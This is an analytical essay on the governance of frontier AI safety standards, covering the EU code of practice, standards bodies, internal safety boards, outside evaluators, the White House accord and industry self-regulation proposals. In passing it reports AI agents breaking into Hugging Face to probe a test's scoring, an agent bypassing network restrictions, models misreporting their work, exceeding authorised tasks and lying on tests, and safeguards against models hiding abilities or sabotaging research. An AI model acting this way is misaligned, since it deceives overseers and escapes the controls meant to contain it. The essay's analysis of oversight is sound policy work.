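The European Union tried to keep companies from controlling the drafting. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and they can show that they comply by following a code of practice. The European Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, to write the code. They produced three drafts before the final version of July 2025. By the Commission's count, more than 1,000 people and organisations contributed, including developers, small companies, academics, copyright holders and civil-society groups.

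Not all participants had the same access. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that developers could attend special workshops with the chairs. Most other participants joined large online meetings, where they could submit written questions and vote on which ones should be answered. The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of how much influence each of them had.

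The chairs had good reason to meet developers, who know best how they test their models and which rules they could follow. The complaint shows unequal access, but not how much that access changed the text. Measuring that would require comparing each draft with what the companies and the other participants had asked for.

The safety chapter of the finished code also relies on frameworks that companies write themselves. But it specifies what a framework must contain in more detail than SB 53 does, and a signatory must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework. Companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but the AI Act still applies to them.

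### Who sits on the formal committees

The AI Act also relies on formal technical standards. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing them, mainly for "high-risk" uses of AI such as choosing job applicants. Once the EU has accepted these standards, a company that follows them will be legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The code, by contrast, covers the general-purpose models themselves.

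In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it identified came from companies or consultancies. This count doesn't measure voting power, because national standards bodies cast the formal votes. But the members' employers still matter, because the members discuss and write the text before those votes.

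Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts to find out how such committees work, because there is little public information about who proposes and drafts standards. The main international committee on AI standards has 45 participating countries and 25 observer countries, but the interviewees reported that civil-society groups, small companies and poorer countries had too little say, largely because participation requires so much time and money. One estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies have well-paid experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society members struggle to find five hours.

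Some interviewees also said that a multinational can have its employees join several national committees. Each country has one vote in the international bodies, so a company that influences several national positions can gain more weight than any single delegation. These are insiders' accounts rather than measurements, but the costs of taking part make them plausible.

OpenAI and several other leading AI developers reportedly took little part in these standards bodies. Internet companies needed common standards because their equipment had to work together. AI models mostly don't have to be compatible with each other, so developers lose little by staying away. Many prefer the faster industry groups.

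Roberts and Ziosi argue for limiting the role of the traditional bodies, in large part because they are slow. International standards take 18 to 36 months, and the bodies need a consensus that may not exist for new problems. Roberts and Ziosi would leave "leading-edge" technical issues, such as how to test the newest models, to industry groups and government AI safety institutes. The traditional bodies would concentrate on better-understood matters, such as how a company should organise its risk management.

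This argument rests on a single case study, of fairness in language models, and Roberts and Ziosi don't claim that it represents every issue. Fairness is unusually hard to standardise because countries disagree about values and have different equality laws. People may find it easier to agree on whether a model can break into a computer network, but the argument about speed applies there too.

Under the proposed division of labour, it also matters which partner writes the technical details. If a formal standard required "adequate testing" and an industry group defined "adequate", developers would decide what a model must do to pass. A government institute could write the details without that conflict of interest, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the standards bodies' links with these institutes appeared weak.

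### An American standard and the companies that use AI

The United States is now trying to write a formal standard for frontier AI. In June 2026, *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), invited industry, government, academia and civil society to join a new project at INCITS, an information-technology standards committee that ANSI accredits. The project is to produce a framework for managing risks specific to the most advanced AI, including the risk that it could assist with cyberattacks and biological threats.

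Frontier developers seem better connected to this project than to the older committees. The Frontier Model Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed it in ANSI's announcement. He was due to moderate a session on the subject in July with experts from Microsoft, the government standards agency NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. ANSI requires the committees it accredits to seek a balance of interests, but charities that can't spare anyone for two years of meetings gain little from an open invitation.

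If the project takes as long as an international standard usually does, it will finish between December 2027 and June 2029. By comparison, Anthropic amended its own policy three times in the three months after version 3.0. Some of the standard's requirements may be out of date by publication unless the committee works unusually fast or keeps them general.

Companies that use AI are also asking for a say. On 19 November 2026, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council. They argue that Washington has so far left them out of the discussion (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*). John Bailey, an adviser to the council, pointed out that AI developers must report safety incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models.

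These companies could improve the standards, because they bear some of the losses when a model fails and are large enough for developers to listen to them. They have good reason to want stricter rules on incident reporting. But Bailey also warned that suddenly shutting down an unsafe model could create new risks for businesses that have built it into critical systems, so these companies might resist a rule that forces a developer to withdraw a model quickly. Their interests also differ from those of people who have no contract with any AI company but could be harmed by a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Those people can't protect themselves by switching to another supplier.

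## Who judges whether AI developers meet the standards

A frontier AI developer's own staff are the first to decide whether a model meets a safety standard, and outsiders can seldom overrule them before a release. Outside evaluators test models when developers invite them to, researchers grade companies from public documents, and some governments now want outside audits.

### Safety officers, committees and boards

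Under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a new model and advises whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leaders then decide, and they can reject the group's advice or act without waiting for it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained assurances that the committee could do so even if the company's thresholds allowed the release.

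The second version of Anthropic's policy left the final decision to the chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy. They had to share their reasoning with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Employees who judge their own company's compliance know its models better than any outsider, but they work for the company that wants to sell those models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* as evidence against letting companies judge themselves.

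Directors may also find their formal powers hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. Directors considering overruling management are likely to remember this, although the dispute was not about whether to release a particular model.

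### The model OpenAI did not release

AI developers' own safety evaluators sometimes stop a product. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company's own testing had shown more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. The model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

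When OpenAI paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up an improvement that customers would have paid for. The model was less likely to stop short when a task became difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had also paused some internal work on the earlier GPT-6 Astra in August until it had stronger security controls.

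Outsiders have little information about the tests on GPT-6.1 Astra besides OpenAI's own description, much of which comes from Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal. They cannot check how often the model misbehaved, what result would have passed, or whether anyone senior argued for releasing it. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests raise*. Outsiders will have the same difficulty judging whether a later version has improved.

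OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and three days before news of the shelving, it disclosed that another agent had bypassed the network restrictions on a training run. It also had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime. A company without a recent scandal or another new model might have decided differently. Estimating how strict OpenAI's staff usually are would also require data on cases in which tests went badly and the company released the model anyway.

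### Evaluators who need an invitation

METR, an American non-profit, is the best-known private evaluator of frontier models. It has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Donors cover most of its costs. This avoids the problem in Gujarat, where the audited firms paid their auditors, but the developer still decides whether METR gets access, for how long and what it sees.

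Those terms affect the results. In April 2025 METR noted that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software. Later that year OpenAI gave METR more information about GPT-5, but the company's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition in the report, so readers could discount the findings, but they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had asked for anything to be removed.

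The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is publicly funded, so no developer can cut its budget, but it tests models by agreement and has no legal power to require a test. It has still published unwelcome results. Mint reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. It published the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model, so the public learned of the risk too late to object to the release.

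In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has a similar role. In its blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI cites developers' partnerships with CAISI as evidence that much of a national safety system already exists. A presidential order in June 2026 asked companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

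The federal government can be much more forceful than this voluntary scheme suggests. That same month it effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, calls this a de facto licensing scheme and proposes replacing it with clear rules. Unless officials write a standard down, developers can't plan to meet it and the public can't tell whether officials apply it equally to every company.

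### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who test a finished model for a few weeks just before its release can't see what happens while the company builds it. They would have missed OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which happened during an internal evaluation, and the September incident, which happened during training.

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators permanently inside frontier AI companies. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the evaluators would have access much like an employee's to internal systems, training processes and safety practices. They would check whether staff followed safety procedures, report incidents as they happened and assess the models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the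 news agency ANI.

Amodei compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large American banks. Both have inside access, but the evaluators have less power. A bank cannot choose or remove its supervisors, who are public officials, even though banks' fees pay for much federal supervision. An AI company chooses its embedded evaluator and, unless the contract prevents it, could end the arrangement after a critical report.

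Another drawback of permanent access is that evaluators who work beside a company's engineers for years may come to share their assumptions. The Gujarat court limited how long an auditor could inspect the same factory, and developers could similarly rotate evaluators. Rotation would be hard at first because few organisations have the necessary skills.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

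The July breach was an early test of how well outsiders can establish the facts about a developer. According to OpenAI's own technical account, the attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that OpenAI promised a public technical report and a review with external advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. On 26 August, OpenAI and the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research published findings. METR counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which had joined the attack.

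METR also concluded that the main aim of the break-in seemed to be to learn how a test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers, as early accounts had said. An outside group therefore got enough access to correct those accounts, and it did so within about six weeks.

But METR could investigate only because OpenAI let it, whereas the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a public authority, can compel companies to produce documents. An official confirmed to Reuters in September that the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. METR's inquiry was also brief, and it covered how the agents behaved, not whether OpenAI had kept to its own framework, which outsiders were already arguing about.

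### Scorecards from public documents

Other researchers grade companies without asking for access. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what 16 companies had disclosed about eight promises they made to the Biden administration. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much tighter limits on AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its *AI Safety Index*.

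| Scorecard | What the graders looked at | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that companies kept their 2023 promises | OpenAI highest at 83%; average just over half |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of safety frameworks | 8% to 35% |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Public information and companies' answers to a survey | C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, D or D− for the other five |

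OpenAI scored 83% on the first scorecard and at most 35% on the second. The two results are compatible because a company can keep modest promises and still have a framework that falls far short of practice in industries such as aviation. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework combining the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%. The frameworks most often lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk, thresholds for pausing development, and methods for finding risks nobody had yet thought of.

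Eleven of the 16 companies in the White House study got zero for protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The average was 17%, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. But Wang and colleagues could grade only what companies made public, and a company with excellent security may have good reason not to describe it. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of protection. That is a fair criticism of a company that made a public promise, but a poor estimate of how easily someone could steal its model.

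Frameworks are easier to grade because the whole text is available, though a high score wouldn't show that the developer followed its framework. The graders also choose the criteria. A developer could object that nobody can yet put a credible number on the risk of an AI catastrophe, and that a framework with an invented number would score higher without making anyone safer.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more of what companies do, but its letter grades depend heavily on the panel's views. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent the loss of human control over AI. Experts who consider that danger remote might have graded those plans less harshly or left the category out. As with the alcohol advertisements, the most useful findings are those that even a sympathetic grader would agree with, such as whether a company has published a framework at all.

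Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that found outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks were still limited. Scorecards can embarrass companies but can't resolve disputes over particular models.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and its first release with a "High" cybersecurity rating under its own framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model passed the company's thresholds on all three of its main hacking tests, which covered security puzzles, flaws in real web applications and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model deserved the rating but applied it as a precaution because it could not rule out that level of ability.

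A High rating is supposed to bring several protections, some against malicious users and others against the model itself, in case it deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automatic monitors to send risky traffic to a weaker model, according to the company's *Cyber Safety*.

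The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put these protections against misalignment in place. If so, OpenAI might have broken its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported both sides of the argument in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified its intent in the safety report it released with the model. It reads the framework as requiring the extra protections only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It also said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

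OpenAI's reading makes some sense. A model that can find software flaws but soon loses track of a long task is less likely to escape its developers' control than one that can also work alone for days. The drafters may well have meant to reserve the most demanding protections for models with both abilities.

Critics answered that OpenAI had published a different rule. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that if the text was unclear, OpenAI should have amended it before the release.

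OpenAI also used two different burdens of proof. It rated the model High for cyber capability because it could not rule that capability out, but it dropped the misalignment protections because tests had not demonstrated autonomy. If it had treated uncertainty about autonomy the same way, it would probably have had to apply the protections even under its own reading of the framework.

### Who could rule on it

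OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had already taken part in the judgment that critics disputed. The board's Safety and Security Committee could have reviewed that judgment, but outsiders had no right to require a review or to see the committee's reasons. Gallagher points out that no independent body could resolve such a dispute before a model's release. By contrast, a company that objects to a rival's advertisement can get a written ruling from the National Advertising Division within months, and the advertiser can appeal if it loses.

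California's attorney general could sue afterwards for a penalty under SB 53, and a court could then interpret the framework. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, so the Midas Project could not. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

A court would have to choose between what the text appears to require and what OpenAI says it meant. In contract law, courts often interpret an unclear clause against the party that wrote it. If they did the same with safety frameworks, developers would have less reason to prefer vague wording.

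The argument resumed after the July breach. The models involved had reportedly worked on their own for days, so Nolan asked whether they had the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had said in February was missing from GPT-5.3-Codex. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought they clearly did and asked where the misalignment safeguards were. These were different models, so the breach doesn't prove that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex. But on OpenAI's own reading, a model with both abilities needed the extra protections.

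It was also unclear whether OpenAI had complied with a second, more serious clause in its framework, which promised to halt further development if a model reached the "Critical" level without suitable safeguards. Several experts thought the July attack met that description. Johnston agreed but noted that OpenAI could argue otherwise, because the definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the agents might not have found the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about whether the models had reached the threshold.

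People can still disagree about whether a developer has met a standard that sets a precise number. Gallagher describes a rule at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

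Google had a similar dispute over what counts as a new model. In its framework, Google promises new risk tests after a material increase in performance. In February 2026 an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its existing evaluations covered the update, then that it had also done additional ones. These accounts come from a campaign group, and Google may have tested the system properly. Someone with access to the unpublished evaluations could have settled the matter quickly.

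### Audits required by state law

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but California's legislators removed that requirement before they passed the bill. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, that requires audits. If a law requires only that a company obtain an independent audit, the company chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.

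How much an audit shows also depends on the standard it checks against. ARI, which counts Illinois among three states with frontier AI laws, says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had fully followed a weak framework. Gallagher expects this to happen with the separate document that Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53, because the document's requirements are so easy to meet.

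The 2025 version of AB 1405, one of two California bills that focus on auditors, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of misconduct. This would have given the public some protection against dishonest auditors, but the company being audited would still have chosen its auditor from the register and paid for the audit.

SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Developers with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Developers would have chosen among the licensed bodies, so those bodies would have had a reason to be lenient if they relied on developers for business, though the attorney general could have withdrawn their licences. The legal protection would have made leniency more dangerous, because a lenient certificate would also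 have weakened the claims of people the model had harmed.

A shortage of qualified auditors could undermine any of these laws. ARI says no independent private market for this work exists yet. It wants the government to do the checking at first and hand over to approved private firms only as the market develops. Auditors also can't do much until someone has settled what to measure and how. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes OpenAI's federal blueprint for relying on third-party audits and risk evaluations without setting out the earlier steps they depend on.

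### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary route. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* reports that Trump also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

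Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator will each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board will receive both sets of findings and make sure that staff fix any problems.

The company chooses the auditor. The accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also does not set up a central fund, so a company that hires an auditor will presumably pay it directly. None of the four layers includes a promise to publish the findings.

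AI Central, an opinion blog, objects that every signatory already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so the accord requires almost nothing new. This is too dismissive of the audit. METR and AISI have mostly tested what models can do, whereas an auditor under the accord would check whether the company's controls work, and several of OpenAI's recent problems were failures of control.

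The accord had no deadlines at first. A White House task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported, and met the signatories on 3 December. CNA (2026) gives the dates that they accepted:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
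| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The accord remains nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and AI Central notes that it has no penalties. A company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment at the next meeting. If it falsely claims to have met the deadline, it might also face action from the FTC, which can act against deceptive statements.

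The deadlines create a practical problem because companies are to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls those auditors will check. According to the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), auditors are to assess whether controls "are operating as intended", and each company decides how its controls are intended to operate. The auditors who certified chemical companies' management systems had a similarly narrow task. The board committees are due to meet by the deadline for the standards, so they may have little audit evidence to consider in their first reviews.

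## The 2026 proposals for an industry standards body and the arguments over them

The White House accord leaves each company to set its own controls and hire its own auditor. Several other proposals from 2026 would have a single body write safety rules for all frontier developers. Most copy FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for American stockbrokers, but they differ on how much power the government should keep.

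*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) details the supervised SRO that Thomas first proposed in April. In June, a Google policy paper adopted the FINRA structure under the name "FARO". Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, made his own proposal on 14 July. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the terms of his proposal and cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar body under the SEC. In September, it emerged that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI with no government supervisor. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would instead have the government set the standards.

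| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who pays | Who judges | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's supervised SRO | SRO staff draft, the board approves | A levy on computing providers | SRO enforcement staff, with appeals | A federal agency, then the courts |
| Google's "FARO" | A FINRA-style body | Industry, if it follows FINRA | No procedure for disputes | A federal agency |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with independent experts on its board | Mostly industry | The body tests models, with government laboratories on national security | The federal government |
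| Treasury-backed plan | A FINRA-style body | Not reported | Not reported | The SEC |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The body that the three companies set up | Not reported | Undecided; it would certify outside auditors | Nobody in government |
| ARI's blueprint | A federal regulator, with input from developers | Developers' fees for private checks, through a public fund | Government examiners, perhaps with private help later | Congress and the courts |

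### How the plan lost its federal supervisor

By early summer, both developers and officials had reason to want written rules. After Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. Thomas thinks neither side believed this improvised approach was working.

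Hassabis's proposal quickly won support. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Hassabis wanted the body to be operating by the end of the year.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House drafted an executive order that did not win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

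The three companies began their discussions before Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea from Hassabis, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that they would go ahead without government oversight. The Authority's name and most of the details about it also come from unnamed sources.

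The companies still describe FINRA as their model, but the Authority would start without statutory authority, mandatory membership or government oversight. In April Thomas listed these as the differences between a supervised SRO like FINRA and voluntary self-regulation.

### What the Standards Authority would do

The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. 李 reports that the working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members thought the government's testing centre, CAISI, had too few resources for the job. Nobody had settled how the Authority and CAISI would divide the work, or what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

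Certifying auditors could improve on the White House accord, which lets a company hire any auditor it likes. But a certificate shows only that an auditor is competent. If developers choose which certified auditor to hire, auditors still have a reason to please them.

The working group considered well-known people for the top jobs, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Some people on the list had not been approached. Barnes and Christiano are experts in the field, but each would have a conflict of interest, because METR might want the Authority's certification and OpenAI would be subject to its rules.

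The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of 4 December 2026, no established news organisation appeared to have reported a launch.

### Thomas's supervised SRO in detail

Thomas would require any company with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations to join the SRO. Only a handful of models on the market meet this threshold today. The supervising agency would update the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. Thomas gives this job to the agency rather than the SRO because the threshold determines who pays to comply and who votes on the rules, so existing members would want to set it in their own favor.

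His April version gave every member firm a seat on the board. In the July version, members would elect a limited number of industry governors, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. FINRA's board, for comparison, has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas wants independent governors with experience of adversarial oversight, more like activist investors than the eminent scientists Hassabis has in mind.

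An independent majority this small is fragile. On a board of 12 independent and 10 industry governors, one independent who sides with the industry produces a tie, and two give the industry a majority. The appointment method makes this more likely. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the sitting independents and the industry governors. Thomas intends this to produce governors the industry respects, but it also lets the industry governors block anyone they expect to be too strict.

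Technical staff, including employees on loan from developers, would draft the rules. The board would approve them and send them to the supervisor. To keep the SRO from stopping after one set of rules, the supervisor could ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and impose its own if the SRO's response was inadequate.

Separate enforcement staff would audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Models would have to pass safety evaluations even if only the developer's own employees used them. If the staff concluded that a company had broken a rule, for example by skipping a required test, and the company disagreed, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy. If that failed, the SRO would hold a formal hearing, and the decision could go to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The SRO would impose lighter penalties,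 such as extra testing, while the supervisor would handle suspensions and large fines. The supervisor could also punish the SRO for failing to enforce its own rules.

Under this procedure, an outside judge would have made the final decision in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, rather than OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI could still have argued that its framework did not require the extra safeguards. However, Thomas does not describe a right for outsiders to bring a complaint, so a group like the Midas Project would still have had to persuade the enforcement staff to act.

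Thomas would pay for all this with a levy on computing providers, who would pass the cost on to their customers. In April he had proposed charging developers fees instead. A levy of 0.1% on $200 billion of computing sales would pay for 200 SRO engineers at $1 million a year each, the salary he uses as a benchmark. No single developer could threaten the budget by withholding its fees, and the statute would set a minimum and a maximum rate. But Google is both a developer and a large computing provider, so the levy would not fully separate the SRO's funding from its members. Thomas also doesn't explain how to charge for computing that a company supplies to itself.

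He would have developers appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the SRO to sign off on evaluations. An officer who lost their job after refusing to approve a model would keep the licence. The officers would form a committee with direct access to the SRO's board, as technical experts have at the SRO for the American electricity grid.

### ARI's alternative: the government writes and judges

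ARI's blueprint covers companies that have trained or started training a model with 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each company would still write its own safety framework, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for what the frameworks must contain and revise them on a fixed schedule. The regulator could change technical requirements as safety science improved, but could not lower the margin of safety. Once the regulator had made a promise part of the minimum, a company could not drop it the way Anthropic dropped its pause pledge.

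ARI separates two questions that the state laws treat as one: whether a developer follows its framework, and whether the framework is good enough. Private verifiers might eventually help answer the first, but only the government would answer the second. If a developer and its examiners disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to halt further development or deployment until they resolved the dispute.

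At first, government staff would do all the checking. If enough qualified private verifiers appeared, each developer would choose one for each type of risk to work alongside the government. In the final phase, the government could replace most of its own examinations by assigning a second verifier. A developer could still pick a lenient verifier, but a marked difference between the two reports would prompt a review. The repeat readings in Gujarat put similar pressure on auditors.

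Developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and a cap would limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer. The cap could not be very strict because there are so few developers. A verifier that earned all its income equally from five developers would get 20% from each, so under a 10% cap it would have to find half its income elsewhere.

The plan depends on capable and reasonably impartial government staff, and recent events give reason to doubt the government will have them. Kahn reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months. The administration had replaced its first choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic. ARI tries to limit political misuse by making emergency orders against a developer expire after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. The whole system would also end after nine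 years unless Congress renewed it.

### Expertise, pay and speed

Supporters of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) point out that developers know the most about their own models. Much of what a rule-writer needs, such as how a company trains its models and what its tests can detect, is a trade secret or exists only in employees' heads. An agency could order a company to hand over documents, but they won't contain everything an experienced engineer knows.

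ARI accepts that developers have the deepest expertise and wants them to have real input, but replies that input is different from authorship. In an earlier policy statement, it argued that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them". The distinction is a good one, because an engineer can explain why a test is unreliable without deciding whether the company must run it. In practice the two designs are closer than they sound. Thomas's supervisor could amend the industry's draft, and ARI's regulator would consult the industry before writing its own. But whoever writes the first draft still has an advantage, since an official with limited time will tend to correct the text in front of her and may not notice what it leaves out.

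A private body could also pay staff more than a government agency can. Thomas argues that Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million a year. He concedes that Congress could give an agency high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures, but says it never has, while it has repeatedly created SROs with these features. The PCAOB, the auditing board, is a partial counterexample because it is private and has compulsory funding, but audit firms elect none of its members. Better pay may therefore require a body outside the civil service, but the industry may not need to help run it. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory instead.

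The argument from speed is strongest for technical details, since a test that was difficult last year may be useless now. In April Thomas proposed that minor updates take effect at once and that the agency be able to suspend them later. In July he wrote that, for constitutional reasons, the supervisor must approve all new rules, which seems to leave less room for quick changes. A body that can change rules quickly can also weaken them quickly, unless it has a restriction like ARI's ban on lowering the margin of safety.

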